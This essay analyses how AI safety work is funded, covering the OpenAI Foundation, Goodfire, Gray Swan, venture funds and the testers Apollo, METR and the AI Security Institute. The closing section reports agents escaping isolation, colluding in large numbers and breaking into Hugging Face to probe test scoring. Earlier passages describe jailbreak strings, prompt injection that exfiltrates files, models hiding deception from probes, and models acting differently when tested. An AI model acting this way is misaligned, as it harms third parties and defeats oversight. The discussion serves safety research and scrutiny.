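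In return, the nonprofit gave up its claim to all profit above the caps. Not For Private Gain, the campaign behind the April letter, estimates that the nonprofit had previously held about 2 per cent of the equity plus all profit above the caps. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, argued that the nonprofit had held most of the company's potential profit and was giving it up for too little. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that he thought a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares.

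Whether the exchange was a bad one depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Let V be the total that the company eventually pays its owners, and C the most that the caps would have allowed investors and employees to take. Ignoring the small ordinary stake and the warrant, the nonprofit would have received V − C under the old design, and it receives 0.26 × V under the new one. The old design pays more if

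V > C / 0.74

If C were $1 trillion, an invented figure, the results would be:

| Total paid to owners | Charity's share under the caps | Charity's share at 26 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| $852 billion | Nothing | $222 billion |
| $1.4 trillion | $400 billion | $364 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The caps would have made the nonprofit far richer if OpenAI came to dominate the economy, and the warrant restores only part of that. But money that arrives after AGI comes too late to fund work on making AGI safe. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, made a similar point in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), writing that the nonprofit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". A smaller sum now could well do more to reduce existential risk than a larger one later, though the old claim was probably better for sharing out the wealth from AGI.

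The first two rows of the table use real valuations. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was seeking new investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. If the Foundation still owns 26 per cent of OpenAI, its stake is worth $222 billion at the lower valuation and $364 billion at the higher. Sales of new shares will have reduced that percentage somewhat. Even so, the higher figure is nearly as much as the cost of the ten-year programme against catastrophes, which Shulman and Thornley put at less than $400 billion.

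### What the OpenAI Foundation has paid for

The Foundation can use donated profit to fund an alarm system for pandemics without having to find a buyer for it. The money comes from OpenAI's customers, whether or not they want such a system.

In October 2025 the Foundation promised $25 billion, 11 per cent of its stake at the lower valuation, for health and what it calls AI resilience. It has set no public deadline for spending the money. In March 2026 Taylor said the Foundation would invest at least $1 billion within the year. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) found that the Foundation had paid out only about $7.6 million in 2024, including $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people.

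The largest totals the Foundation had published by October 2026 add up to about $455 million. About half is for medical research, with $100 million in a first set of grants that began with Alzheimer's disease and more than $125 million for scientific datasets. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) justify the datasets in *Public Data for Health* by arguing that no single institution has enough incentive to fund them. This is the standard argument for a public good, but better data on drug development has little to do with human extinction.

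Another $100 million is for community groups. The Foundation gave $40.5 million to 208 of them in December 2025 and later added $9.5 million, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. It awarded another $50 million to 163 organisations in October 2026, as it announced in *Supporting Communities* (2026).

AI resilience accounts for the rest, a little over $130 million in grants that the Foundation was still finalising in June. Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs the programme, describes four areas in *Resilience in the age of AI*: biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. He writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on making AI systems do what people intend, and that he now sees this as one part of the problem. The wider definition is reasonable, but it puts research on how teenagers use AI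 in the same budget as research on losing control of it. Less than a third of the published total is for resilience, and the share that bears on existential risk must be smaller.

For example, the Foundation gave $17.2 million to SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that looks for new diseases in wastewater and nasal swabs. SecureBio reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it could notice an engineered virus that matches nothing on a list of known threats. According to SecureBio, the grant is meant to cut the time from taking a sample to a usable result from 14 days to three, and to pay for collecting swabs in three more cities. If infections doubled every three days, a warning 11 days earlier would come when about a thirteenth as many people had caught the disease.

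The case for counterfactual impact is fairly good. SecureBio's laboratory could already process more than 80 samples a week, but ran well below that because supplies cost too much. Charities were already paying for some of the work, including $570,000 for the same early-warning project from Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* grants. SecureBio expects a system that could protect a whole country to cost much more, and hopes the results will help governments decide whether to buy one.

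### Other fortunes from company shares

AI companies have also given money directly, in much smaller amounts. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI helped start a fund for independent safety research through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Four philanthropic donors also contributed, including Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. The fund raised just over $10 million and has made two rounds of grants, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. Anthropic alone spent that much on computing every twelve hours in 2025. The companies can free ride on one another's donations too, so we should expect them to give little.

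OpenAI later gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that OpenAI has no say in which projects receive the money. In August 2026 the company chose 14 organisations for another set of grants. Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research* describes one of them, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which is building an international system for sharing warnings about AI and biological weapons.

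The pledges by Anthropic's founders and staff could bring in far more. At the price on the first day of trading, every 1 per cent of Anthropic that they give away would be worth about $17.5 billion. But donors still have to turn their pledges into grants, and they can choose causes unrelated to AI.

Much of the charitable money for reducing existential risk already comes from successful technology companies. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, draws mainly on the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Tallinn's giving began with money from Skype, which was unrelated to the risks he wanted to reduce. He has since invested in AI companies and led Anthropic's 2021 funding round, so his wealth now depends partly on the industry he worries about.

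### A donor that grows richer with the risk

Holding shares in an AI company has one advantage for a charity concerned about AI risk. If the technology advances faster than expected, the danger grows, but so does the charity's budget for dealing with it. An endowment in government bonds would not grow in this way.

But the OpenAI Foundation also has to decide when OpenAI should hold back a release. If its safety committee blocked a major release and the company lost a tenth of its $852 billion value, the Foundation would lose about $22 billion, almost as much as it has promised to give away. The agreement with California forbids directors to consider that loss in safety decisions, but nobody can check whether they do. A well-meaning director could easily tell themselves that $22 billion of medical research would have done more good than a delay.

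The conflict also affects which safety work gets funded. Pandemic detection doesn't reduce OpenAI's sales and may make it easier to defend the release of models with extensive knowledge of biology. A campaign for a legal limit on large training runs might reduce risk more per dollar, but it would also reduce the value of the Foundation's shares. The conflict can matter even if the Foundation vetoes nothing, because organisations that hope for a grant may soften their criticism without being asked.

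SecureBio had to deal with this problem because it also tests OpenAI's models for biological risks. Its testing team has separate leadership and a separate budget, the grant can fund only detection, and the Foundation accepted that SecureBio may publish whatever it likes. These terms protect the current grant, but a harsh report could still affect the next one. A donor can give up its influence over each grant by letting someone else choose the recipients, as OpenAI did with the Alignment Project, but it can still decline to refill the fund.

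The Foundation could go further by selling some of its shares. Its right to appoint directors comes with the Class N stock, so it could apparently sell ordinary shares without losing control. If OpenAI were valued at $1.4 trillion, selling a tenth of the Foundation's stake would bring in about $36 billion. If the Foundation gave that money outright to a charity with its own board and no OpenAI shares, the charity could support the company's critics for decades, whatever happened to the share price.

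## Goodfire, Gray Swan and venture capital for safety tools

Anthropic and OpenAI sell AI, and some of the resulting money or shares go towards reducing risk. Other start-ups sell the safety work itself. Goodfire, in San Francisco, makes tools for seeing and changing what happens inside an AI model. Gray Swan, in Pittsburgh, attacks its customers' models to find their weaknesses and sells software that blocks such attacks. Both have raised venture capital, and neither gave a revenue figure when it announced its latest funding.

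### Seeing inside a model

Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded Goodfire in June 2024. Ho and Balsam had worked together at a recruiting start-up, and McGrath had helped found Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how AI models work internally. According to a company profile by Contrary Research, Ho had written six months before the founding that start-ups working on short-term safety problems would inadvertently put themselves in a position to deal with long-term risks.

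A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which researchers call activations. To a person they are meaningless. Goodfire's first product, Ember, made sense of them with a sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network that rewrites each list as a sum:

activations ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed pattern, called a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature in a given text. Training pushes nearly all the f's to zero for any one text. The few features that remain active often match something a person can name, such as sarcasm or a request for computer code. An Ember user could turn a feature up or down and see how the model's answers changed.

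Ember was cheap. Contrary Research gives prices of $0.35 to $1.90 per million tokens (fragments of words), depending on model size, and a limit of 50,000 tokens a minute per customer. Running the larger model at that limit for a full year would have cost about $50,000. Goodfire has since added more expensive products. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, a podcast interview with Balsam, puts the price of a research project staffed by Goodfire's engineers as high as seven figures. Silico, a software agent that does similar research, costs $1,000 a month per user. Goodfire plans discounts and grants for people working on safety.

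In February 2026 Goodfire raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* lists as partners Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a nonprofit that builds AI models of DNA. It also reports that Goodfire halved the rate at which a language model made things up, and found a new class of biological markers for Alzheimer's disease by studying a model built by another company, Prima Mente. Customers will pay for both kinds of work, but the Alzheimer's research has almost nothing to do with extinction. The work on made-up answers matters more, because it tests whether people can find an unwanted behaviour inside a model and remove it.

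Goodfire has released free sparse autoencoders for two of Meta's Llama models. In June 2026 it also published research on detecting evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A hospital has little reason to commission such a study. Goodfire's investors are in effect paying for it, as long as they believe that basic research will lead to better products.

### Attacking models for a fee

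Gray Swan grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University by Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter. In 2023 they and their colleagues published an automatic way to find strings of text that made chatbots ignore their safety rules. Strings found using freely available models often worked on commercial ones too. A university had paid for this research, which was a public good.

Gray Swan sells protection against the same kind of failure. It runs a public contest called Arena, in which more than 15,000 people try to make AI models misbehave. Gray Swan (2026) reports that the contest has produced over a million useful records of attacks. The company uses these records to train Shade, which automatically attacks a customer's model before release, and Cygnal, which watches a model in use and blocks dangerous behaviour. When it raised $40 million in May 2026, Gray Swan had more than 20 customers, including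 Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

Most businesses want this protection because they are giving AI agents access to their data. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or an email, and an agent that reads them may follow them and send out confidential files. Frontier developers can use similar attacks to test whether a stranger could persuade their models to help make a pathogen, so Gray Swan's work for them may lower existential risk directly. Its work for a retailer probably doesn't, because someone who wants help with a pathogen doesn't need the retailer's shopping assistant. Neither kind of customer learns much about how a model with harmful aims of its own would behave when nobody was attacking it.

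Gray Swan has a commercial reason to keep its attack records private, since a rival could train on them. But publishing every working attack would also help criminals, so secrecy harms the public less here than it would in interpretability.

Kolter has a conflict of interest. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, he was chairing its Safety and Security Committee, which can stop the release of a model. In May 2026 he was still Gray Swan's chief scientist, and Gray Swan did not mention his OpenAI post when it announced its funding. The committee could benefit Gray Swan by being strict, because OpenAI would need more tests, or by being lenient, because that could keep an important customer happy. His two roles also matter to Anthropic and Meta, which pay Gray Swan to look for flaws in models that compete with OpenAI's.

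Few people know as much about breaking AI models as Kolter, so OpenAI would lose expertise by excluding him. It would be reasonable for him to recuse himself from any decision that relies on Gray Swan's results or affects its contract, and for OpenAI to disclose each recusal. Without disclosure, outsiders have to take his independence on trust.

### What an investor needs

Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up programme Y Combinator, set up the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund to back young companies of this kind. Its terms appear in McKay, in *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups*. The fund pays $100,000 now for shares that it will receive later, at a price that values the company at no more than $10 million. That buys about 1 per cent. When the company later issues new shares to raise more money, the fund's percentage falls. If it falls by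 half, the return is

multiple = 0.005 × V / $100,000

where V is the price of the whole company at exit, meaning a sale or a stock-market listing. To make 100 times its money, the fund needs an exit at $2 billion.

Early investors set that target because they lose money on most of their companies. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into 100 of these investments. Ninety return nothing, nine return five times the money, and one returns 100 times. The fund gets back $14.5 million, a return of less than 4 per cent a year over ten years, before its own fees.

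If a sound small company with sales of $5 million a year sold for $25 million, the fund would receive only $250,000, even if it still held its full 1 per cent. The company's founders could have done useful safety work and become rich, but the investment would hardly have helped the fund. Investors therefore have good reason to avoid founders who want to run a consultancy, or to push them towards a larger market.

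Buyers of AI security companies have so far paid much less than $2 billion in the best-known deals. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024 without disclosing the price. In 2025 F5, which sells networking and security software, agreed to pay $180 million for CalypsoAI. The same year Check Point bought Lakera for a reported $300 million, and Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI for reportedly about $650 million. In the last three deals, a stake of half a per cent would have returned about 9, 15 and 33 times the original $100,000. But if one company in twenty sold for $300 million and the rest failed, the fund would lose a quarter of its money.

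Goodfire's newest investors paid a high price. To triple their money, allowing for some dilution from new shares, they need Goodfire to be worth about $4.7 billion. If buyers paid ten times annual revenue, Goodfire would need about $470 million a year, equivalent to 39,000 Silico users or 235 research projects at $2 million each.

Frontier developers could supply only a little of this revenue. In the discussion under *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind counted about five such customers. He doubted that any would pay more than $25 million for Goodfire's methods, because each could rediscover them for less. He thought companies adapting open models would be better customers. These companies are numerous and less expert, but their models are further from the frontier, where the extreme risks are likely to appear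 first.

In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Ralston compares AI safety to cybersecurity, a $300 billion industry that made people willing to do business online. He argues that safety won't spread through philanthropy and regulation alone. His fund has backed a company that proves where an AI computation took place, another that defends small businesses against hackers, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which works on insurance. But he concedes that purely profit-driven solutions are unlikely to solve existential threats from misaligned systems, and he wants public money and international cooperation for those.

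Ralston expects safety to speed the spread of AI, just as cybersecurity sped the growth of the internet economy. That faster spread would cancel part of the benefit.

### Hobbhahn's case for AGI safety products

Marius Hobbhahn thinks some companies can do better on extreme risks than Ralston's concession implies. He founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models and has itself become a PBC. In *The case for AGI safety products*, he argues that some tools can be profitable and make AGI safer. He uses "AGI" to mean systems that can carry out research projects that would take a human expert six months or more. He is less sure that his argument holds for far more capable systems.

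His argument depends first on today's safety work remaining useful for later systems. He expects the first AGI to be a larger version of today's models, with the same basic design but trained with more data and more trial and error. In that case, much of what people learn about today's models will still apply. Software for running evaluations would need only modest changes. Computer security depends more on what a system can reach than on how it works inside. Even if people could no longer read an AI's reasoning, they could monitor the code and messages it would still have to produce. Hobbhahn accepts that anyone who thinks safety depends on a theoretical breakthrough should reject the whole idea.

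He also needs lessons to transfer between problems. A company wants to stop its AI from leaking customer records. Society wants to know whether an AI inside a developer is secretly working against its makers. Hobbhahn sees two ways for work on leaks to help with the hidden threat:

- **The method may be general.** Once researchers have a good way to read a model's internals, they can look for many kinds of behaviour with it.
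- **The same defence may stop both.** Strict limits on who can open a file work against a dishonest employee and against a misaligned AI.

Ordinary faults also happen thousands of times a day, so a company can try a fix, see whether it works and try again.

Access control is the more convincing example, because it can stop an AI from opening a file whether the AI tries to by mistake or on purpose. Monitoring is harder to transfer, because everyday faults aren't deliberately concealed. A tool may catch 99 per cent of made-up answers and still miss a model that behaves well until it has a chance to do harm. Researchers can partly test for this by training a model to have a concealed aim and asking a team that hasn't been told the aim to find it with the product. If a company regularly published the results, including failures, they would be a better guide to transfer for buyers and donors than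 its sales figures.

Goodfire has announced funding rounds totaling about $207 million. How much this money reduces extreme risks depends heavily on how much of the work it funds applies to them. If a tenth does, the money is worth about as much as a $21 million grant to a charity that works only on extreme risks. If a hundredth does, the equivalent grant is about $2 million.

Hobbhahn expects AI to do more and more safety research, with automated systems that design tests, attack models and monitor them as they run. He wrote that an organisation might usefully spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for this in 2026 or 2027. He thinks investors can supply such sums faster than donors can.

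Donors now have far more money than this argument assumes, because of the OpenAI Foundation's shares and the pledges by Anthropic's founders and staff. Investors can still provide money faster, since wealthy donors can take years to turn a pledge into grants. But venture capital is no longer the only plausible source of a $100 million computing budget.

Hobbhahn's last premise is that the market for AI safety, like many markets, still has to be created. This answers the objection that people who care about extinction should do something else, because somebody who cares only about money will make any safety product that is profitable. The people who understand extreme risks best mostly work in charities or at the frontier developers. A purely commercial founder would struggle to hire them, and would have no reason to prepare for a danger before customers had seen it.

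He thinks almost all theoretical work should stay in nonprofits, because no customer wants it and a company would soon have to drop it. He would also keep most AI governance work there, apart from some consulting. For good research that could make a small profit but would never grow enough to interest investors, he suggests a nonprofit, a small consultancy or a loss-making part of a larger organisation.

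A researcher may not know at the start which of these fits. Hobbhahn proposes that funders pay for six months of exploration. They would then receive shares if the project becomes a company, and the money would count as a donation if it becomes a nonprofit. He names several programmes that come close to this, including Catalyze Impact, Seldon Lab and the def/acc programme at the start-up investor Entrepreneur First.

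### What customers can teach

Other advocates of safety start-ups put more weight on feedback. A researcher funded by grants can spend years on the wrong problem, because grant-makers rarely use the results and often learn little about whether they worked, while a company with a useless product runs out of customers. Selling a method also spreads it to organizations that a published paper wouldn't reach. For example, a bank that ignores research on AI control may still have a budget for security software. Governments can also more easily require a safeguard that companies can already buy.

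Relying on donors is risky too. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, so did a charitable fund that had granted about $32 million to AI safety projects in six months. A start-up can approach dozens of investors, but they tend to lose interest in an industry at the same time.

Customer feedback is most likely to improve a safety product when customers can see it fail. If Gray Swan's software lets an attacker through, the customer may find out within days and demand a repair. If a product fails to prevent human extinction, nobody will be left to report it. Between these extremes, customers judge products by what they notice. They may prefer a monitor that raises few false alarms to one that catches a rare and dangerous act, because false alarms take up their time every day. Likewise, when a start-up fails, we learn that too few people wanted its product at the price, but little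 about whether the product made anyone safer.

Advocates also suggest breaking the safety problem into parts and starting with one small enough to finish. A founder could begin with consulting, learn what clients need and build something more ambitious later. This is sensible advice, but it conflicts with what venture investors need. A consultancy can pay for itself without them. Once it takes their money, it has to look for a market big enough to support a very large exit.

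### How a safety company drifts

Hobbhahn calls the main danger getting "pulled sideways" and gives three examples. A company might start by selling safety tests to AI developers, then find that they will pay more for capability tests and training environments. It might build a monitor for dangerous behaviour that customers find also shows them how to improve a model's performance. Or it might find that AI developers are too small a market and move on to ordinary businesses whose problems have little to do with AGI.

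Training environments are the worst of these for existential risk because they make models more capable. They can use nearly the same software as safety tests. Both give an AI a task and score the result, and they differ only in whether the score is reported or used to train the model. A company could turn a safety test into a training environment in an afternoon.

Hobbhahn worries that founders, himself included, will always find a reason why the profitable choice is also the safer one. They may argue, for instance, that more revenue will pay for more safety work, which is sometimes true. Founders could make that claim testable by writing down in advance how much of the budget will go to safety and which products they won't sell. Goodfire's mission and PBC status wouldn't create such commitments, since a PBC's directors only have to balance its purpose against profit.

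Goodfire's statements have changed a little. When it announced its first $7 million in 2024, it said it aimed to mitigate catastrophic risks. Its February 2026 announcement discussed reliable, steerable models and discoveries in biology, and called alignment nonnegotiable, but did not mention catastrophe. This change of wording is weak evidence of drift, and the company had offered to edit models as well as inspect them from the beginning. The more serious dispute is about training.

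### Training a model on its own internals

In ordinary training, an algorithm adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, after each example so that the model would do slightly better next time. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, by McGrath, describes a model that learns from maths answers written in pirate style. The model gets better at maths and also starts to talk like a pirate. Goodfire wants to use features to separate the part of the adjustment that improves maths from the part that teaches pirate talk, and apply only the first.

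Deleting the pirate feature from the adjustment doesn't work. Training still rewards the model for sounding like a pirate, so the model learns another way to represent it. Goodfire says other methods avoid this by steering what the model learns without working directly against the training signal.

Critics fear that the same thing could happen with deception. Suppose researchers have a probe, a small detector that reads a model's activations and signals when the model is lying. If they penalise the model whenever the probe signals, the model might become honest, or it might come to represent its lies in a form that the probe can't detect. The probe would give no signal in either case, so the researchers could no longer use it to tell whether the model was lying. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a forum post from February 2026, asks whether Goodfire is doing what safety researchers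 call "the most forbidden technique".

Goodfire has some evidence for its approach. To reduce made-up answers, it ran its probe on a copy of the model that training did not change. The model being trained wrote an answer, the copy read it, and the probe examined the copy. The trained model therefore had to change what it wrote to improve its score, because rearranging its own internals wouldn't affect the copy. Made-up answers fell by half, and after billions of tokens of training the probe could still detect them in the trained model as well as in the copy.

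That is a good result for made-up answers, but it doesn't settle the question for deception, where a more capable model might learn to write text that misleads the frozen copy too. McGrath also proposes training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. Training tools have to use little compute because they run constantly, while a test before release can be slow and thorough. He admits that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent ideas, so a model that evades one may evade others. A reader of *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* objected that training pressure would shift to the parts of the model nobody yet understands.

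*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends the research on more general grounds. All training rewards a model for a measurable proxy for what people want, and training on internals might catch problems that behaviour doesn't reveal, such as a model acting well only because someone is watching. The author also doesn't trust any lie detector built so far, so researchers may be protecting a test that doesn't work. The author considers some versions of the research more dangerous than others. Repeatedly retraining the probe during training seems likely to produce a model that no probe can read, while training against a fixed probe may still allow a new probe to work afterwards.

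The best reply seems to come from a commenter on the same post, who argued that developers under pressure won't wait for proof that a technique is safe. If it appears to stop a model from cheating on its tasks, they will use it unless somebody has already shown that it hides the problem, which leaves the burden of proof on the people with the least money.

There is therefore a good case for doing this research, but a much weaker one for selling it to a frontier developer. McGrath agrees that such methods would need extensive testing before anyone used them in a frontier training run, and he writes that Goodfire is not trying to build superintelligence. The DeepMind researcher did not think Goodfire mainly planned to sell training methods to the leading developers. But Goodfire will have to earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year to satisfy its investors, and it gains from selling a promising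 method early. Anthropic is one of those investors, having joined the $50 million round described in Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. Goodfire could reduce the worry by publishing the independent tests that a training method must pass before a frontier developer can buy it.

### Who would have built it anyway

Goodfire's counterfactual impact is smaller than its output. A week before it announced Ember in December 2024, a rival called Tilde, which had raised $8 million, released its own product for controlling models through sparse autoencoders. Someone would have sold this kind of tool without Goodfire, although a company with less money might have developed it more slowly and given less of it away. McGrath would probably have continued interpretability research if he had stayed at DeepMind.

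The purchases by Cisco, F5, Check Point and Palo Alto Networks weaken Gray Swan's case in this respect, because they show that large security companies already wanted to sell protection for AI and that customers would have had other suppliers. Gray Swan therefore has to be better or earlier than those suppliers would have been, which can still matter a lot. If its attacks reveal a flaw in a frontier model's biological safeguards six months before anyone else finds it, the developer has six more months to fix it.

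Charities and governments make similar tools without needing an exit. Hobbhahn praises Inspect, which the UK government's AI Security Institute built for running evaluations, and Docent, which the nonprofit Transluce built for examining how AI agents behave. He thinks companies could have made both. But a company would have had to charge for them or use them to sell something else. A small charity with no security budget can use Inspect for free.

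## AI model testing by a company, a charity and a government institute

The AI Security Institute, the British government body that built Inspect, also tests AI models. Two other organisations do similar work with different funding. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, relies on donations. Apollo Research, in London, started as a charitable project in 2023 and became a PBC in January 2026. The three often test the same models. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a charity that grades AI companies on safety, that it had given early versions of its o3 model to METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs, a company now called Irregular. The British and American government institutes also had early access.

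Testing a model lowers risk only if someone acts on the result, for instance by fixing a fault or delaying a release. A developer that invites testers learns about faults early. It can also tell customers and regulators that outsiders have checked the model, which benefits the developer even if the testers missed the most dangerous fault. Developers therefore have some reason to prefer a tester who is respected but not too thorough.

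### Budgets, staff and pay

The AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has £66 million a year (roughly $90 million), more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. It cannot offer its staff shares, and it pays much less than frontier developers do. In 2025 it advertised technical jobs at about £65,000 to £145,000 a year, and about half of the top figure was an allowance on top of normal civil-service pay.

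METR names at least 25 technical staff. Its donors include the Audacious Project (a funding scheme at the conference organiser TED), Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the AI Security Institute. It earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office on measuring the risk of losing control of AI. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, writes that METR has to compete with AI developers for staff because the developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on fine details of how they train their models.

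Less is known about Apollo's finances. Open Philanthropy gave it a $2.18 million grant while it was still a charitable project, on top of earlier support in 2023. Apollo has not said how much it raised from investors in 2026. As a company, it can give its staff shares, which could be worth a lot if it succeeds.

| | Apollo Research | METR | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of money | Investors, customers and some donors | Donors | Taxes |
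| Can offer staff shares | Yes | No | No |
| Money from AI developers | Can sell them evaluations and software | None | OpenAI gave $7.5 million to a research fund that the Institute created |
| Free computing from developers | Yes, in its work with OpenAI | Yes | Access to models before release |

METR says it takes no payment for assessing developers' risks, but it accepts large numbers of free tokens. If a set of tests used 10 billion tokens at $10 per million, free access would save METR $100,000. METR promises to disclose any conflict of interest it can't remove, but a developer could still cut METR's research budget by ending the free supply.

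OpenAI's gift to the Institute's Alignment Project funds outside research, so it doesn't directly reward the Institute for a favorable report. But it gives the government a reason to stay on good terms with a company it tests.

### How Apollo became a company

Apollo Research (2026) said it converted because demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and it would struggle to meet that demand as a nonprofit. It also expected frontier AI safety to become a large market and wanted to help shape that market.

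Apollo needed capital to develop software before customers paid for it. As a charity, it could have charged for its work, but it couldn't have sold shares to raise the money. Its product, Watcher, monitors AI coding agents and blocks dangerous actions, such as leaking a company's secrets. With Watcher, Apollo is acting on Hobbhahn's argument for safety products.

The venture fund 50Y led Apollo's seed round, its first substantial sale of shares. The other investors include Ralston's Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund. Ralston has also donated to the charity METR, so he has supported both kinds of organization. Apollo says that its investors understand and support its mission. It had more offers than it needed, so it could choose among investors. It may have less choice when it needs a much larger sum.

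Apollo had been a project within a larger charity, its fiscal sponsor, which held its money and its intellectual property, such as software and methods. American charities may not give their property to insiders, so Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property that the new company wanted, and the company paid the charity that amount. Without this sale, investors would have received donor-funded property for free.

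But a fair price for the software may leave out much of what donors created. Apollo's reputation and its contacts at AI developers moved with its staff, and both would be hard to price. A single payment also gives the charity no share of any later success. If the price was $2 million and the company sold itself for $300 million in five years, the charity would still have only $2 million. If it had instead taken 5 per cent of the shares, and later share issues had halved its stake, it would have $7.5 million. However, most start-up shares end up worth little, and a charity that owned part of Apollo would face a small version of the OpenAI Foundation's conflict of interest.

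Apollo also reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors". These directors must be independent of the company and its funders, and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of rapid AI progress. The board had three seats in January, so he had a third of the votes. If it grows to six, the two mission directors will still have only a third.

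Apollo's mission directors can see what management is planning, object to it and resign publicly if they lose the argument. Because Apollo depends on being trusted, a public resignation would hurt the company. But unless Apollo's charter gives mission directors a veto, the other directors can outvote them on whether to sell training environments to AI developers or sell the company itself. Anthropic's trust and the OpenAI Foundation have more formal power, since each can choose a majority of its company's board. Apollo says it is working on further safeguards.

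Donors still fund Apollo's governance work and some of its research. This lets it do work that no customer would order, such as its guide to how governments could prepare for losing control of AI. But if a donor pays $1 million for a study that Apollo would have done anyway, Apollo can spend the $1 million it saves on Watcher, and the donor has in effect subsidised Apollo's investors. Donors can limit this by asking what Apollo would have spent without them and by requiring it to publish the results.

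Apollo has shown little sign of drifting towards whatever sells in its first months as a company. It specializes in studying scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) makes evaluations of today's models a "second priority", behind research on how scheming arises, because such tests can't show what the next generation will do. This moves Apollo towards the kind of research that customers are least likely to buy. In February, Apollo also declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, so it doesn't give a verdict on every model it receives from a developer.

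These are early signs, and investors rarely put much pressure on a start-up in its first year. A better test will come if Watcher sells well and Apollo has to choose between hiring engineers to work on it and keeping researchers studying scheming.

### Access matters more than fees

All three testers depend on developers for access to the models they test. British law doesn't require developers to give the Institute access before release, so the Institute relies on their goodwill as much as METR and Apollo do.

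That goodwill can produce useful results. In 2025 the Institute attacked early versions of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the Institute attacked them again. According to OpenAI, the two teams met about once a week from May until it released GPT-5 in August. The Institute reported more than a dozen weaknesses, and OpenAI fixed some of them in its products. British taxpayers funded the Institute's testing, which was a public good.

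In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model (METR, 2026). It received a version without the usual safety restrictions and could read the reasoning the model wrote before answering. METR had refused OpenAI's money, but OpenAI still controlled what it could publish, because METR had signed a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. METR disclosed this at the top of the report, which at least let readers take it into account.

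Until recently, outsiders mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why this isn't enough. Developers use their models internally long before they sell them, so a misaligned model could do serious damage, such as tampering with its successor, before any outsider had tested it. The danger also depends on how a developer monitors its models and responds to warnings, which nobody can learn from the model alone. A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested.

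An embedded evaluator, by contrast, can look at earlier versions of a model, training records and the developer's own monitoring. This evidence is more relevant to existential risk, but the developer must trust outsiders with its most valuable secrets and will want something in return, usually control over what they do and publish.

### METR's report on the Hugging Face attack

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI took four more days to work out that its agents had probably carried it out.

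OpenAI then let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from another nonprofit. METR reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another had found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. METR judged that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

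OpenAI published its own account on the same day. METR's report gave the public a second account from people who owned no shares in OpenAI and took no fee from it. The report is also rare evidence that many AI agents might work together in ways their developer neither planned nor noticed, a danger people had mostly discussed in theory. None of these agents threatened humanity, but a developer that can't see what 1,200 agents are doing together would have the same problem with more capable ones.

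The investigation was less thorough than its conclusions might suggest. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI at first gave the three researchers two days on site and later invited them back twice, for six days in total. To read all the material in that time, three people working eight hours a day would have had to get through about eight messages or files a minute. The researchers delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that these agents' output often missed key details or was wrong.

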